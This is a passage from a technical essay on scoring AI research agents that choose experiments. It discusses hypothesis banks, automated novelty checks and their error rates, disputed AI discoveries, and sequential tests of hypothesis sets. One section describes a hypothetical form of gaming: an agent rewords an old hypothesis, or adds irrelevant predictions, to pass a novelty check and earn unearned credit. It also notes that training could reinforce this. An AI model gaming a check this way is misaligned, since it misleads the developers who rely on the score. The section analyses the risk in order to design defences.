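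The most interesting result in favour of a fixed list comes from the medical experiment. Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on guessing games, using a list of 50 diseases for each of dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology. They then tested it on MediQ, a benchmark of simulated consultations. The model asked five questions, GPT-5 answered as the patient, and another copy of GPT-5 chose the diagnosis from four options. In 95 dermatology cases whose correct diagnosis was not on the training list, accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 per cent. In 92 cases from other specialties, it rose from 84.8 to 90.2 per cent.

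Those gains are four and five cases, each about the size of the uncertainty in the accuracy figures. The model also saw the four options before it asked any questions, and these included the correct diagnosis, which was missing from the list used to compute the reward. An agent would not have this help if a serious rival hypothesis were missing from its bank.

Even so, the contrast with the mammal test suggests that a model can find an answer missing from its list if the questions that lead to it also help tell the listed answers apart. With a list of 50 skin diseases, the model has a reason to ask where a rash started, and the answer is useful for a fifty-first disease too. The mammal list gave it no reason to ask anything that separates mammals from other animals.

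The same would hold for a hypothesis bank. The salmon bank, for example, could have included the hypothesis that ozone turns some other tyre chemical into the poison. That hypothesis also predicts that fish survive experiment 2, so the experiment would have earned credit even though nobody had thought of 6PPD-quinone. Developers might therefore get more from entries that predict different results for many experiments than from a larger number of similar entries. The plant results suggest that size can help too, since the solve rate rose from 28.0 to 40.7 per cent when the list grew from 100 animals to 200, though Kriz and colleagues found a smaller effect elsewhere.

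### Experiments that only help later

A useful experiment can earn no credit even when the list is complete, if the score covers only one step. Kriz and colleagues show this with an artificial diagnosis task that has 32 diseases and 24 tests, only eight of which work in any one case. A further test reveals which eight work but gives no information about the disease. Its immediate information gain is therefore zero, and a model trained on one-step rewards did not use it. A model whose reward included the following step learned to run it first, and after five tests it could identify the disease in 75.0 per cent of cases, compared with 30.2 per cent for the one-step model. They trained each model once, and in ordinary Twenty Questions the benefit of including the following step was small.

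In the salmon example, looking further ahead would not give experiment 2 any more credit. Every hypothesis in the scored set makes the same prediction about it, so neither result would change their probabilities, and therefore could not make any later experiment more valuable when scored against that set.

### Choosing data under a wrong model

In the straight-line example from Rainforth and colleagues, the experimenter measures only at the ends of the range. A numerical version shows how much harm a wrong model can do.

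Suppose an experimenter believes that y depends on x along a straight line and can take measurements anywhere from x = −4 to x = 4. The variance of the estimated slope is

σ² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and x̄ is the average of the chosen points. Ten evenly spaced measurements give a sum of about 65 in the denominator. Five at each end give 160, which cuts the variance by more than half. Expected information gain favours the ends for the same reason. If the noise is normally distributed with a known variance, the information gain depends only on where the experimenter measures and not on the results, so no result can lead the procedure to try the middle.

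Now suppose the true relationship is y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², the curve in one of the simulations in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. Ignoring noise, the measurements are −15 at one end and 1 at the other, and the line through them is y = 2x − 7. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so these measurements can't reveal the curvature. But at x = 0 the line predicts −7, while the true value is 1. Over the whole range, the line's mean squared error is 34.1, six times that of the best possible straight line. Taking more measurements at the ends only makes the experimenter more confident in this line.

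In the simulations, the choice of measurements made little difference to the final error when the fitted equation had the right form. When the fitted equation was a straight line but the true relationship was curved, choosing measurements for information alone did worse than a criterion that also favoured representative points, meaning points spread like those at which the experimenter would later use the line. A third criterion, which also favoured points where errors were likely to offset each other, did better still. But when the relationship was more strongly curved and representative points got only a little weight, the second and third criteria both did worse than random choice.

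*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* also shows why no such criterion can fully solve the problem. It divides the prediction error into the error of the best available line, the error from failing to find that line, and an interaction between them. The choice of data affects only the last two terms, because no set of measurements can make a linear model fit a curve exactly. Similarly, no rule for choosing experiments could add the ozone product to the salmon bank.

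The counterpart to representative experiments in the salmon investigation is the test by Spromberg and colleagues with real road runoff, the water that matters in the streams. If the scored set had contained only metals and hydrocarbons, neither that test nor the one with artificial storm water would have earned credit, because both explanations predicted that the salmon would die in both tests. But the two results together counted against both explanations.

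*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) measures the effect of a milder fault, in which the experimenter is wrong only about the noise. In one simulation, the experimenter divides 100 subjects between two versions of a product and estimates the success rate of each, but the results vary more than the experimenter assumes. Dividing the subjects at random gave a typical error of 0.109, and the supposedly optimal division gave 0.106, only 3 per cent lower. The paper's robust method, which gives the data less influence on the experimenter's beliefs and also chooses a different division, reduced the error to 0.071.

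The robust method achieved that lower error by giving all 100 subjects the same version, which produces a good estimate of one success rate but no new information about the other. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to compare hypotheses. Optimisation can still help when the model is wrong. In a second simulation, where the experimenter fitted a straight line and underestimated how often extreme results occur, the standard optimal design reduced the error from 0.682 to 0.257, and the robust method improved on that only slightly.

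Robust methods can also be the wrong remedy when a hypothesis is missing. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) give the example of a search for two hidden signal sources. When some readings are corrupted, standard design measures in the wrong places and fails to locate both sources. Their method finds them by giving less weight to readings that look contaminated. That makes sense if a surprising result is probably an equipment fault. But if fish survive a mixture that every listed hypothesis predicts will kill them, their survival may be the best clue to the missing explanation, and a method that discounts it would make it harder to discover that the list is incomplete.

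### How far Twenty Questions is from open research

Twenty Questions is much easier to score than a scientific investigation. GPT-5 can already answer whether a puffin can fly, so its predictions are probably accurate for most questions. A scorer for the salmon example would have to predict what happens to fish in a mixture that nobody has tested. In the game, the player also learns when it has found the answer, and questions cost nothing.

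A gap might do more harm in research than in the mammal test, because a research agent may never have encountered the rival hypothesis that its bank lacks. The small model presumably knew about birds, fish and insects before its training, and it still got worse at finding them. But the harm could also be smaller in research. Every training game in the mammal test had the same gap, whereas a developer would probably train a research agent on many questions, each with its own bank. If only a few of the banks were stale, the agent might learn from the others to run the kind of experiment that the stale ones don't reward.

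Kriz and colleagues could measure the damage because they knew what they had left out and could test the model on it. The chemistry benchmark by Kuroki and colleagues would allow a similar test in a setting much closer to science. A developer could remove some of its 20 mechanisms from the scored set, keep them in the simulator as possible correct answers, and train an agent on the resulting reward. Comparing that agent with one trained with all 20 in the scored set would isolate the effect of the omission, which the mammal test could not do.

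## How can a system tell that a hypothesis is not in the published literature?

No search can prove that nobody has published a hypothesis. A system can look for a match in the papers it has access to and flag the hypothesis as new if it finds none. Several research agents already check their own ideas this way. In tests, the best checks recognise nearly every reworded copy of a paper when they are given the original. Finding the right paper is harder, and so is recognising an old idea that an agent has reached without copying it.

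A system has to search both the hypothesis bank and the wider literature before it calls a hypothesis new. The bank is short, so the system can compare the agent's hypothesis with every entry. A hypothesis that matches none of them in meaning or in predictions is out-of-bank, but it may still be in a paper that the developers missed or that appeared after the bank closed. In the salmon example, 6PPD-quinone is missing from a bank that closed in 2015, but Tian reported it in 2021. Even if a hypothesis is new to the literature, that does not mean the bank is stale, since the bank can still contain viable rivals to it.

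### A five-step procedure

A flagging procedure needs five steps: restating the hypothesis, retrieving possible matches, comparing meaning, comparing predictions, and deciding whether to flag it. Existing novelty checks perform versions of every step except comparing predictions, which is a proposal.

The first step is to restate the hypothesis, because an agent's own description can be vague. "Tyre wear is driving the loss of urban salmon" could refer to 6PPD, the product of its reaction with ozone, or some unnamed chemical. A usable restatement gives the claim, the mechanism and some predictions. One example would be that 6PPD washes off tyre particles and poisons coho, so the fish should die in clean water with only 6PPD added. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ClaimNov, a check in which a small language model reduces a research proposal to between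 one and four claims and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result. The Idea Novelty Checker, described in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), uses an idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application. Both schemes suit proposals for AI research, but neither includes the idea's predictions.

The Idea Novelty Checker searches for related papers in two ways. It searches with keyword queries and likely titles written by a language model, and it looks for passages of about 500 words that are similar to the whole idea. It then keeps the 100 closest papers using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure their similarity. A language model ranks these papers by how many aspects of the idea they share, and the checker keeps the top ten.

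ClaimNov compares meaning by rating how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). The rating depends on which claim came first. An earlier claim that 6PPD is the poison covers a new hypothesis that the poison is "a chemical in tyres", but an earlier claim about "a chemical in tyres" does not cover the 6PPD hypothesis, because the narrower hypothesis makes predictions that the broader one does not.

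To compare predictions, the system would use the probabilities that the scorer already needs to compute discrimination credit. It would give the agent's hypothesis and a possible match a probability of one half each, then calculate the expected information gain of every available experiment. If no experiment's expected gain reaches a small threshold, such as 0.01 bits, the system would treat the two hypotheses as the same.

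The decision then has three outcomes. If the hypothesis matches a bank entry, the scorer treats it as that entry. If it matches a paper but no entry, it is published but missing from the bank. If it matches neither, the system flags it as new and records which sources it searched and when. For any match, the system should name the paper so that a person can check it.

### Wording, meaning and predictions

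A check that matches wording can miss an old hypothesis, because a language model can easily reword it. Liu and colleagues tested this by having a model turn published papers into proposals with four levels of disguise. The mildest only changed a report of finished work into a plan. The next paraphrased the text, and the last two also changed the motivation, the order and the names. AutoResearchClaw, a research agent with a keyword-based check, caught 90 of the 100 most mildly disguised proposals and none of the other 300.

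New hypotheses can also fail such a check by resembling old ones. "6PPD kills the salmon" and "a product of 6PPD kills the salmon" share nearly all their words, but they predict opposite results when the water contains 6PPD and no ozone. A more sophisticated measure of similarity can still make this mistake. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written research ideas, combines a score based on similarity to retrieved papers with a language model's judgment:

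novelty = 0.7 × similarity-based score + 0.3 × model's score.

Both scores are higher for newer ideas. In an invented example, the model correctly gives the ozone-product hypothesis 0.9, but the hypothesis resembles papers about 6PPD, so its similarity-based score is only 0.1 and its total is 0.34. An old hypothesis in unusual language gets a similarity-based score of 0.8 and a correct 0.2 from the model, for a total of 0.62. Because the similarity-based score has 70% of the weight, a correct judgment by the model often cannot change the order.

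A system can still use keywords to find papers that might match a proposal, provided that something else decides whether they do. Liu and colleagues tested BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by shared keywords, on disguised proposals. It ranked the original paper first every time, though each search covered only about 20 papers. It did much worse when they used its score with a cut-off to decide whether a proposal was new.

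Two hypotheses that make the same predictions for every available experiment should count as one, just like duplicate entries in a bank. Otherwise, the system would flag the second as novel even though it leads to no new experiment. The threshold also allows for small errors in the estimates. If the fish has a 0.90 probability of dying under one hypothesis and 0.85 under the other, an experiment where the predictions differ only in this way is worth 0.004 bits, so the system merges the two. 6PPD and its ozone product stay separate because experiment 2, which keeps ozone out, is worth 0.53 bits.

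Whether two hypotheses count as distinct depends on which experiments are available. The system would count metals and petroleum hydrocarbons as one hypothesis if the laboratory could run only experiments 1 and 2, but as two once it could also run experiment 3, which uses metals alone. The system would therefore need to keep both descriptions on record and repeat the comparison whenever a new method became available.

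Comparing predictions can also fail, because a language model that estimates the probabilities may give different predictions for two wordings of the same claim. Giving it the restated claims instead of the agent's own prose should reduce this risk, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

### Error rates of automated checks

A novelty check can make two errors: marking a published hypothesis as new (a false flag) and treating a new hypothesis as published (a missed flag).

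Shahid and colleagues tested the Idea Novelty Checker's final judgment on 32 ideas that two experts had labelled, supplying ten relevant papers for each idea. The checker agreed with the experts on 81 per cent of the ideas. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.59. The prompt from AI Researcher, an earlier proposal generator, reached 78 per cent and a kappa of 0.52. The reported improvement of about 13 per cent is the relative increase in kappa, and the checker agreed with the experts on only one more idea than the AI Researcher prompt did. The same experts had also written the worked examples in the checker's prompt, which probably helped it.

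Their definition of novelty also doesn't fit a hypothesis bank. It counts an idea as new if it differs from every retrieved paper in just one respect, which may be how it is tested or the field of application. The metals hypothesis would therefore become new if an agent proposed it for trout, or proposed a different test of it.

Language models have also tended to overrate the novelty of old ideas. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and converted the reviewers' novelty ratings to a five-point scale. They gave seven models each idea with its related work. No model correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas in the lowest category, "not novel". Most of their ratings were 3 or 4. Yet the models' explanations included most of the reviewers' arguments, so they often identified the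 overlap with earlier work but didn't lower the rating enough. The strongest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, and newer models may do better.

These tests supplied the relevant papers. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how much accuracy a check loses when it has to find them itself. They asked GPT-4o to disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When they showed a model both the proposal and its source, it recognised the match about 89 per cent of the time. When it had to search Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, the rate was 69 per cent for GPT-4o and 51 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin and the literature-search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 proposals they were tested on.

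Shahid and colleagues found an even larger effect of retrieval in a test on 58 already known ideas. Their full system recognised 90 per cent of them. The figure fell to 14 per cent when the last step ranked papers by general relevance instead of by the aspects they shared with the idea. This drop is surprising because the two versions shared eight of their ten papers on average, though the two that differed may usually have included the decisive one. The test also contained no new ideas, so a checker that labelled every idea as known would have scored 100 per cent.

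Liu and colleagues provide the most thorough evaluation. They set a cut-off of March 2026, after the training data of the models they used, to limit the chance that a model would remember the answers. To test known ideas, they disguised 95 papers from after the cut-off in four ways each, producing 380 proposals. They ran every check twice, once with the original paper among those supplied and once without it. Without the original, the proposal is new relative to the remaining papers, so the check should classify it as new. A second set of new ideas contained 400 machine-written proposals. According to a language model, none of their contributions appeared in earlier papers, and at least one appeared in a paper after the cut-off.

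| Check | False flags: disguised papers marked as new | Missed flags: original paper removed | Missed flags: later-published ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 3% | 5% | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 3% | 8% | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 5% | 31% | 39% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 0% | 24% | 52% |
| AI Researcher | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Except for ClaimNov, these checks come from systems that generate research ideas or carry out research. AI Researcher never flags a disguised paper as new, because it labels almost everything old. It compares a proposal with five papers separately and rejects it if any comparison suggests the same problem and approach, so a single mistaken match is enough to reject a new idea. ClaimNov's final judge instead assesses all the claims and their closest matches together.

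The low error rates for ClaimNov and CoI-Agent need several qualifications. Each check on a disguised paper had a pool of at most 20 papers to consider. When the pool held about 200, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 hardest disguises it was tested on, down from 35. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the disguises and acted as the final judge. When ICLR reviewers had said that a particular paper already established one of a submission's claims, ClaimNov ranked that paper first in only 21 per cent of cases. All the ideas concerned AI research, so the figures may not apply to explanations of why fish die.

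The most important caveat for a hypothesis bank is that ClaimNov seems to miss most rediscoveries. Liu and colleagues took 407 machine-written ideas, each of which a model had matched to a single earlier paper. Nobody had disguised the ideas, and the generator had not set out to copy the papers. ClaimNov recognised only 18 per cent of them as old. The same judge recognised 55 per cent when it read the eight nearest abstracts instead of ClaimNov's list of claims. The labels are noisy. A human check confirmed nine of 15 matches, and the labelling model had read the same abstracts as the judge. But of those nine, ClaimNov caught one and the judge with the abstracts caught seven.

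ClaimNov's low rate of missed flags seems to come partly from leniency towards ideas that overlap with earlier work, rather than from accuracy in telling new ideas from old ones. In the human check, reviewers confirmed only 28 of 45 later-published ideas as new and judged that the other 17 had already been done. ClaimNov had marked all 17 as new.

An agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone can therefore still produce old ideas that pass a check. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for reuse in 50 machine-written research documents: 36 new proposals generated with AI Researcher's code, four that its developers had published as examples, and ten papers by AI Scientist. In 24 per cent of the documents, the experts found that the method was a direct copy or largely a combination of a few earlier papers, and the original authors confirmed this. The figure was 36 per cent when it included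 cases in which the original authors could not be reached.

The experts knew they were looking for copying, which may have made them too ready to find it, and some source authors did lower the scores. But novelty reviewers who are not told to look for reuse can miss it. One of AI Researcher's published examples described a method that matched one in a 2023 paper step by step, and the experts in the original study had not noticed. AI Researcher's own novelty check removed only about 1 per cent of its proposals.

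### Disputed discoveries

Two disputes about AI discoveries show why a system should not treat "no match found" as proof that a hypothesis is new. In the first, the parts of the hypothesis had been published, but not together. In the second, another group says it already knew of the finding but had not published it.

In 2025, Google presented a hypothesis about bacterial gene transfer as a success for its Co-Scientist system. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had asked the system how certain genetic elements, which travel between bacteria inside virus-like particles, reach so many species. It proposed that the elements use tails from different viruses, which matched the group's then-unpublished results. *New Scientist* then reported that the system's input had included a 2023 paper in which the group had already described the elements taking tails from viruses. In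 2023, the researchers thought the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, but they later found that the elements could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces of the answer had all been published, but separately.

Whether this hypothesis counts as new depends on how the system compares it with the 2023 paper. A system that compares individual claims would find a match, because both versions make the same claim about tails. A system that compares predictions would check whether an available experiment could distinguish the two versions. Supplying tails only from outside the cell should do so, because transfer would then be possible in the newer version but not in the older one. Co-Scientist's proposal should count as a separate hypothesis if it included tails from outside the cell. If it said only that the elements use tails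 from various viruses, much of it had already been published.

The second dispute began in September 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that agents running on its Claude model had made a discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists. About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and the other for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

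Anthropic claimed less novelty than the announcement's title suggests. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic said only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system, including the repeats and the additional protein.

Days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude, as The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet summarises the same dispute in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*. Mestre said that his team had studied the system for four years and used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three, but had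 not yet published its findings. He raised the possibility that the team's work had helped to train the model. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biology team had no access to such records.

The dispute is over who found the system first and whether Claude reached the result independently. A search of published papers could not settle it, because both sides' accounts are consistent with the system being absent from the literature. These questions matter for scientific credit, but a hypothesis bank contains only published explanations, so a "no published match" flag would be correct even if Mestre's account is right. The flag would be wrong only if someone took it to mean that nobody had thought of the idea.

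### Disguising an old hypothesis as new

If a novelty flag relaxes the scoring, an agent can gain by presenting an old hypothesis as new. Suppose an agent in 2011 favours metals as the cause of the salmon deaths. The bank contains hydrocarbons, a plausible rival, so the agent has to run experiments that could favour hydrocarbons over metals. If it renames the metals "cationic residues from friction materials" and receives a flag that lets it write its own rivals, it could choose traffic noise and earn credit for ruling out an implausible cause.

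Nobody appears to have tested whether a research agent trained against a novelty check learns to pass it by rewording existing work. Gupta and Pruthi do report rewording that could pass such a check. In the proposal that matched the 2023 paper, a "weighted adjacency matrix" (a table of the connections in a network) had become a "resonance graph". They suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. The model could also have recalled the method and reworded it only because a prompt that asks for new ideas encourages new vocabulary. In either case, a reward for passing a novelty check would reinforce the rewording.

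Training would also give an agent many attempts. ClaimNov missed 8 of the 100 hardest disguises. The training method in the Twenty Questions experiment compared eight attempts from the same position. If each disguise had an independent 8 per cent chance of passing, about half of all groups of eight would contain at least one that passed, and training would make that kind of disguise more common. An error rate measured on disguises that were not optimised against the check is therefore likely to understate how often the check would miss disguises during training. Liu and colleagues suggest that ClaimNov could serve as a reward for training research agents, but they did not test this.

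Feedback could make the problem worse by showing an agent what it needs to disguise, although it also helps a generator that is trying to find something new. In a small pilot with 40 ideas, Liu and colleagues connected novelty checks to an idea generator. After each rejection, the generator received the reason and the name of the matching paper, and it could try again up to three times. ClaimNov rejected only three of the initial ideas and CoI-Agent rejected one, too few to show which effect was stronger. In training, developers could record the explanation but withhold it from the agent.

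Comparing predictions is a more direct defence. Renaming metals does not change what happens to fish in water that contains only metals, so the renamed hypothesis still matches the bank entry. To escape the match, the agent would have to predict a different result and accept the consequences if that prediction failed. A separate model should restate the hypothesis, using the predictions the agent committed to before its experiments. If the agent could revise its predictions after the novelty check, it could disguise those too.

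The agent could still add a genuine but irrelevant prediction. "Metals kill the salmon, and also turn the foam on the stream grey" predicts a different result from the metals entry in an experiment on foam. The system should therefore compare only predictions about the facts that the hypotheses are supposed to explain, here the salmon deaths. Liu and colleagues did not allow the disguises they tested to add new contributions, so their results do not show how well existing checks would handle this trick. An overly strict rule can also reject new ideas. When Liu and colleagues rejected any proposal whose central claim appeared in a single earlier paper, they caught every disguise but also rejected 57 per cent of the later-published ideas.

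### The cost of a wrong flag

A false flag can release an agent from a bank that was working well, and training can teach the agent to seek more false flags. A missed flag leaves the agent with its existing bank, which does harm if the bank is stale but may do none if the bank contains a rival hypothesis that is still plausible. False flags are therefore probably worse on average, although nobody has measured the harm from either.

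The number of each depends on how many hypotheses are really new. The following illustrative calculation applies three versions of the check by Liu and colleagues to 1,000 hypotheses, and assumes that every old one is an undisguised rediscovery. The versions differ only in what the final judge reads. The calculation covers two cases. In the first, 10 per cent of the hypotheses are new, as might happen when an agent works on well-studied questions. In the second, 70 per cent are new, which is roughly what the expert study by Gupta and Pruthi would imply for systems that generate ideas.

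| What the judge reads | 10% new: false flags | 10% new: missed flags | 70% new: false flags | 70% new: missed flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov's list of claims | 741 | 2 | 247 | 11 |
| The list and the nearest abstracts | 579 | 6 | 193 | 44 |
| The nearest abstracts only | 405 | 12 | 135 | 82 |

When 10 per cent of the hypotheses are new, 88 per cent of ClaimNov's flags are false. It correctly flags about 98 new hypotheses but also flags 741 old ones. Even the strictest version is wrong in 82 per cent of its flags. If every old hypothesis were a disguised copy that ClaimNov caught at its reported rate, there would be only 31 false flags, still about a quarter of the total. So when most hypotheses are old, many of a check's flags can be wrong even if its error rate is low.

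The table can also help developers choose between the versions. When 10 per cent of hypotheses are new, switching from the list of claims to the abstracts prevents 336 false flags and adds about ten missed ones, so it is worthwhile unless a missed flag does more than about 33 times as much harm as a false one. When 70 per cent are new, the switch prevents 112 false flags but adds 72 missed ones, and the threshold falls to about 1.6 times. Developers would therefore need to estimate how often their agent proposes something new, which they could do by having experts examine a random sample of its hypotheses, including those the check did not flag.

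## How can a system tell that the bank contains no serious rival?

To tell whether the bank contains a serious rival to the agent's leading hypothesis, a system has to check how well the hypotheses fit the evidence. It cannot tell this from a novelty flag. The salmon investigation includes three situations that need different checks.

| What has happened | In the salmon investigation | What reveals it |
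|---|---|---|
| The evidence counts against every bank entry, but the leading hypothesis fits | 2019: 6PPD fits, while metals and hydrocarbons do not | A count of live rivals |
| The evidence counts against every hypothesis in the scored set | 2015: fish survive artificial storm water that contains both metals and hydrocarbons | A test of the whole set's predictions |
| A rival missing from the bank fits as well as the leading hypothesis | 2019: 6PPD's ozone product fits as well as 6PPD | No test on the existing data |

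The two 2019 situations occurred together. A system could have detected that metals and hydrocarbons were no longer plausible explanations, but not that the ozone product was missing from the bank.

### Counting live rivals

The count uses the probabilities that the scorer already needs for discrimination credit. For each bank entry B, the system calculates

r(B) = P(results so far | B) / P(results so far | L),

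where L is the leading hypothesis. It then counts the entries for which r(B) is at least 1/k, where k is the factor that the developer stated in advance. In the 2019 example, the evidence favours 6PPD over each bank entry by about 49 to 1, so with k = 10 the count is zero. This count is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried it on a research agent.

The choice of k determines how weak a rival can be and still count. If two hypotheses start out equally plausible and the evidence favours one by 10 to 1, a perfectly decisive experiment between them yields an expected 0.44 bits, compared with only 0.08 bits at 100 to 1. A developer who set k at 100 would therefore count entries that the agent would learn almost nothing by testing.

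The system should merge duplicates before it counts, and leave out any entry that no available experiment can separate from the leading hypothesis.

The agent's hypothesis has an unfair advantage in this comparison because the agent wrote it after seeing the earlier results and can add details that make those results look almost certain. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of ten past results, while a rival written beforehand assigns each of them 0.75. Together, the ten results then favor the agent's hypothesis by about 16 to 1, so the rival drops out of the count even though it predicted all ten fairly well. Estimating the probabilities from the restated hypothesis, as in the novelty check, could reduce this advantage. Results that arrive after the agent has committed to its predictions are better evidence.

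A count of zero can mean that the bank is stale or that the evidence has settled the question, as it may have for 6PPD-quinone. Someone has to look for a missing rival to tell which.

A count above zero can mislead too. In 2011, with metals as the leading hypothesis and hydrocarbons in the bank, the count would have been one. Both hypotheses then failed the artificial storm water test, but if the fish's survival had been equally improbable under both, r(B) would not have changed and the count would have stayed at one.

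### Testing the whole scored set

To catch this failure, the system has to check how well the hypotheses predict the results, in addition to comparing them with each other. Any long series of results is improbable, even under the correct hypothesis, so the system can't raise an alarm just because the results so far are very improbable under every hypothesis. If each of fifty experiments has a 0.9 probability of turning out as expected, the probability that all fifty do so is about 0.005. An ordinary significance test corrects for this, but a system that repeats the test after every experiment will eventually reject a set that contains the correct hypothesis.

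Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, use a test that avoids both problems. They apply it to a model class, a set of equations that differ only in the values of their adjustable parameters. The scored set takes the place of the model class here. Before each experiment, the system commits to an alternative forecast, which gives a probability for every possible result. After n experiments, it calculates

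Eₙ = P(results | alternative forecasts) / P(results | best member of the class).

The system picks the best member of the class after seeing the results, which makes the class harder to reject. It rejects the class when Eₙ reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a correct class.

For the artificial storm water, suppose that the metals and hydrocarbons explanations each assign death a probability of 0.9, and that the alternative forecast assigns it 0.5. Each survival multiplies E by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each death multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Ma and colleagues set α at 0.025 for the first class they test, so the threshold for E is 40. Three survivals in a row bring E to 125, and the system rejects both explanations even though it has no candidate for the real cause.

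The threshold remains valid however often the system checks E. If one of the listed hypotheses is correct and the fish die with probability 0.9, an experiment multiplies E on average by 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. E therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. The probability that the gambler ever reaches £40 is at most one in 40, because a higher probability would make the games profitable on average. This bound, called Ville's inequality, requires the system to fix each forecast before it sees the experiment's outcome.

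After a rejection, Ma and colleagues revise the class and start a new test with a stricter threshold, which is 120 for the second class, 240 for the third, and so on. This keeps the probability of ever rejecting a correct class below 5 per cent. In their simulations, the first test rejected a correct class 2.1 per cent of the time, within its limit of 2.5 per cent.

The same reasoning limits one error in the count of live rivals. If a bank entry is true, the evidence has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever favouring a false leading hypothesis by 10 to 1. This limit holds only if both hypotheses' predictions came before the results, which is another reason to distrust a leading hypothesis that the agent fitted to old evidence.

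A rejection shows that something in the set's predictions is wrong, but not what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the general problem that scientists cannot tell from a failed prediction alone which of the beliefs behind it to give up. The fish might have survived because the metals were in a form they could not absorb, or the scorer might have been wrong to expect death with a probability of 0.9. The second possibility is a particular concern for a bank whose probabilities come from a language model, since errors in the estimates could make the system reject a good set.

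### Finding the experiment that exposes the error

The test can detect a failure only if someone runs an experiment that reveals it. Ma and colleagues use a small mathematical example to prove that an agent seeking information within its own model class may never run such an experiment.

The example has two experiments. Experiment A measures an unknown quantity θ, with normally distributed noise of variance σ². Experiment B has the same noise, and the model says that its average result is zero, whatever θ is. The model is right about A, but the true average in B is some other number, Δ. If the uncertainty about θ after n runs of A has variance vₙ, another run is expected to provide

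½ log₂(1 + vₙ/σ²) bits

about θ. This value shrinks with each run but never reaches zero. B is always worth exactly zero, because according to the model its result has nothing to do with θ. A learner that always chooses the experiment with the higher value therefore runs A for ever. If the variance starts at σ², the first run of A is worth 0.5 bits and the 101st is worth 0.007 bits. By then the learner knows θ very precisely and still has the wrong value for B, which a few measurements could have corrected if Δ was large.

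B scores zero for the same reason as experiment 2 in the salmon example and "Is it a mammal?" on the list of mammals. Occasional random experiments would get the learner out of this trap, but they would be an inefficient way to search thousands of possible experiments.

Ma and colleagues' system proposes a change to the model and an experiment together. It considers "edits", such as adding a delay or an outside force to the equations, and looks for experiments in which the edited model's predictions are far from anything that a single member of the current class could produce. That member must fit all the experiments at once. Suppose that two experiments have the same unknown average under the current model, but their true averages differ by twice the standard deviation of the noise. If the system runs only one of the experiments, it can always adjust the model's average to fit. If it runs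 both, with a share w of the measurements going to one of them, each measurement provides on average 2w(1 − w) nats of evidence against the class. This is zero when all measurements come from one experiment and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are equally divided. At that maximum rate, E should reach 40 after about seven measurements. In the simulations, rejection took between 12 and 28 per cent longer than this kind of calculation predicts.

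### How well it worked in simulation

The main benchmark has 400 simulated systems whose quantities change over time. In each one, the starting model omits a mechanism, and the method has 32 experiments to find it. Ma and colleagues first used 2,000 other systems to train the policy that proposes edits and experiments.

| How the method works | Mechanisms recovered | Candidate models fitted per system |
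|---|---|---|
| Spreads experiments evenly | 47.0% | 38 |
| Chooses experiments on which its candidates disagree | 57.75% | 41 |
| Starts with a much larger library of candidates | 77.0% | 422 |
| Uses the sequential test, but chooses edits and experiments separately | 79.5% | 68 |
| Uses the sequential test and chooses edits and experiments together | 89.5% | 46 |

The method based on disagreement between candidates is the closest to discrimination credit, and it scores almost 32 points below the best method. But the two methods differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't measure the harm from choosing experiments by disagreement alone. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because both methods use the same sequential test. Choosing edits and experiments together adds ten points (95 per cent interval 6.5 to 13.75).

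The larger library also did surprisingly well, recovering 77 per cent of the mechanisms. This suggests that developers could avoid many failures by starting with a longer list, if they can work out the predictions of every entry. That is much harder for written explanations than for equations.

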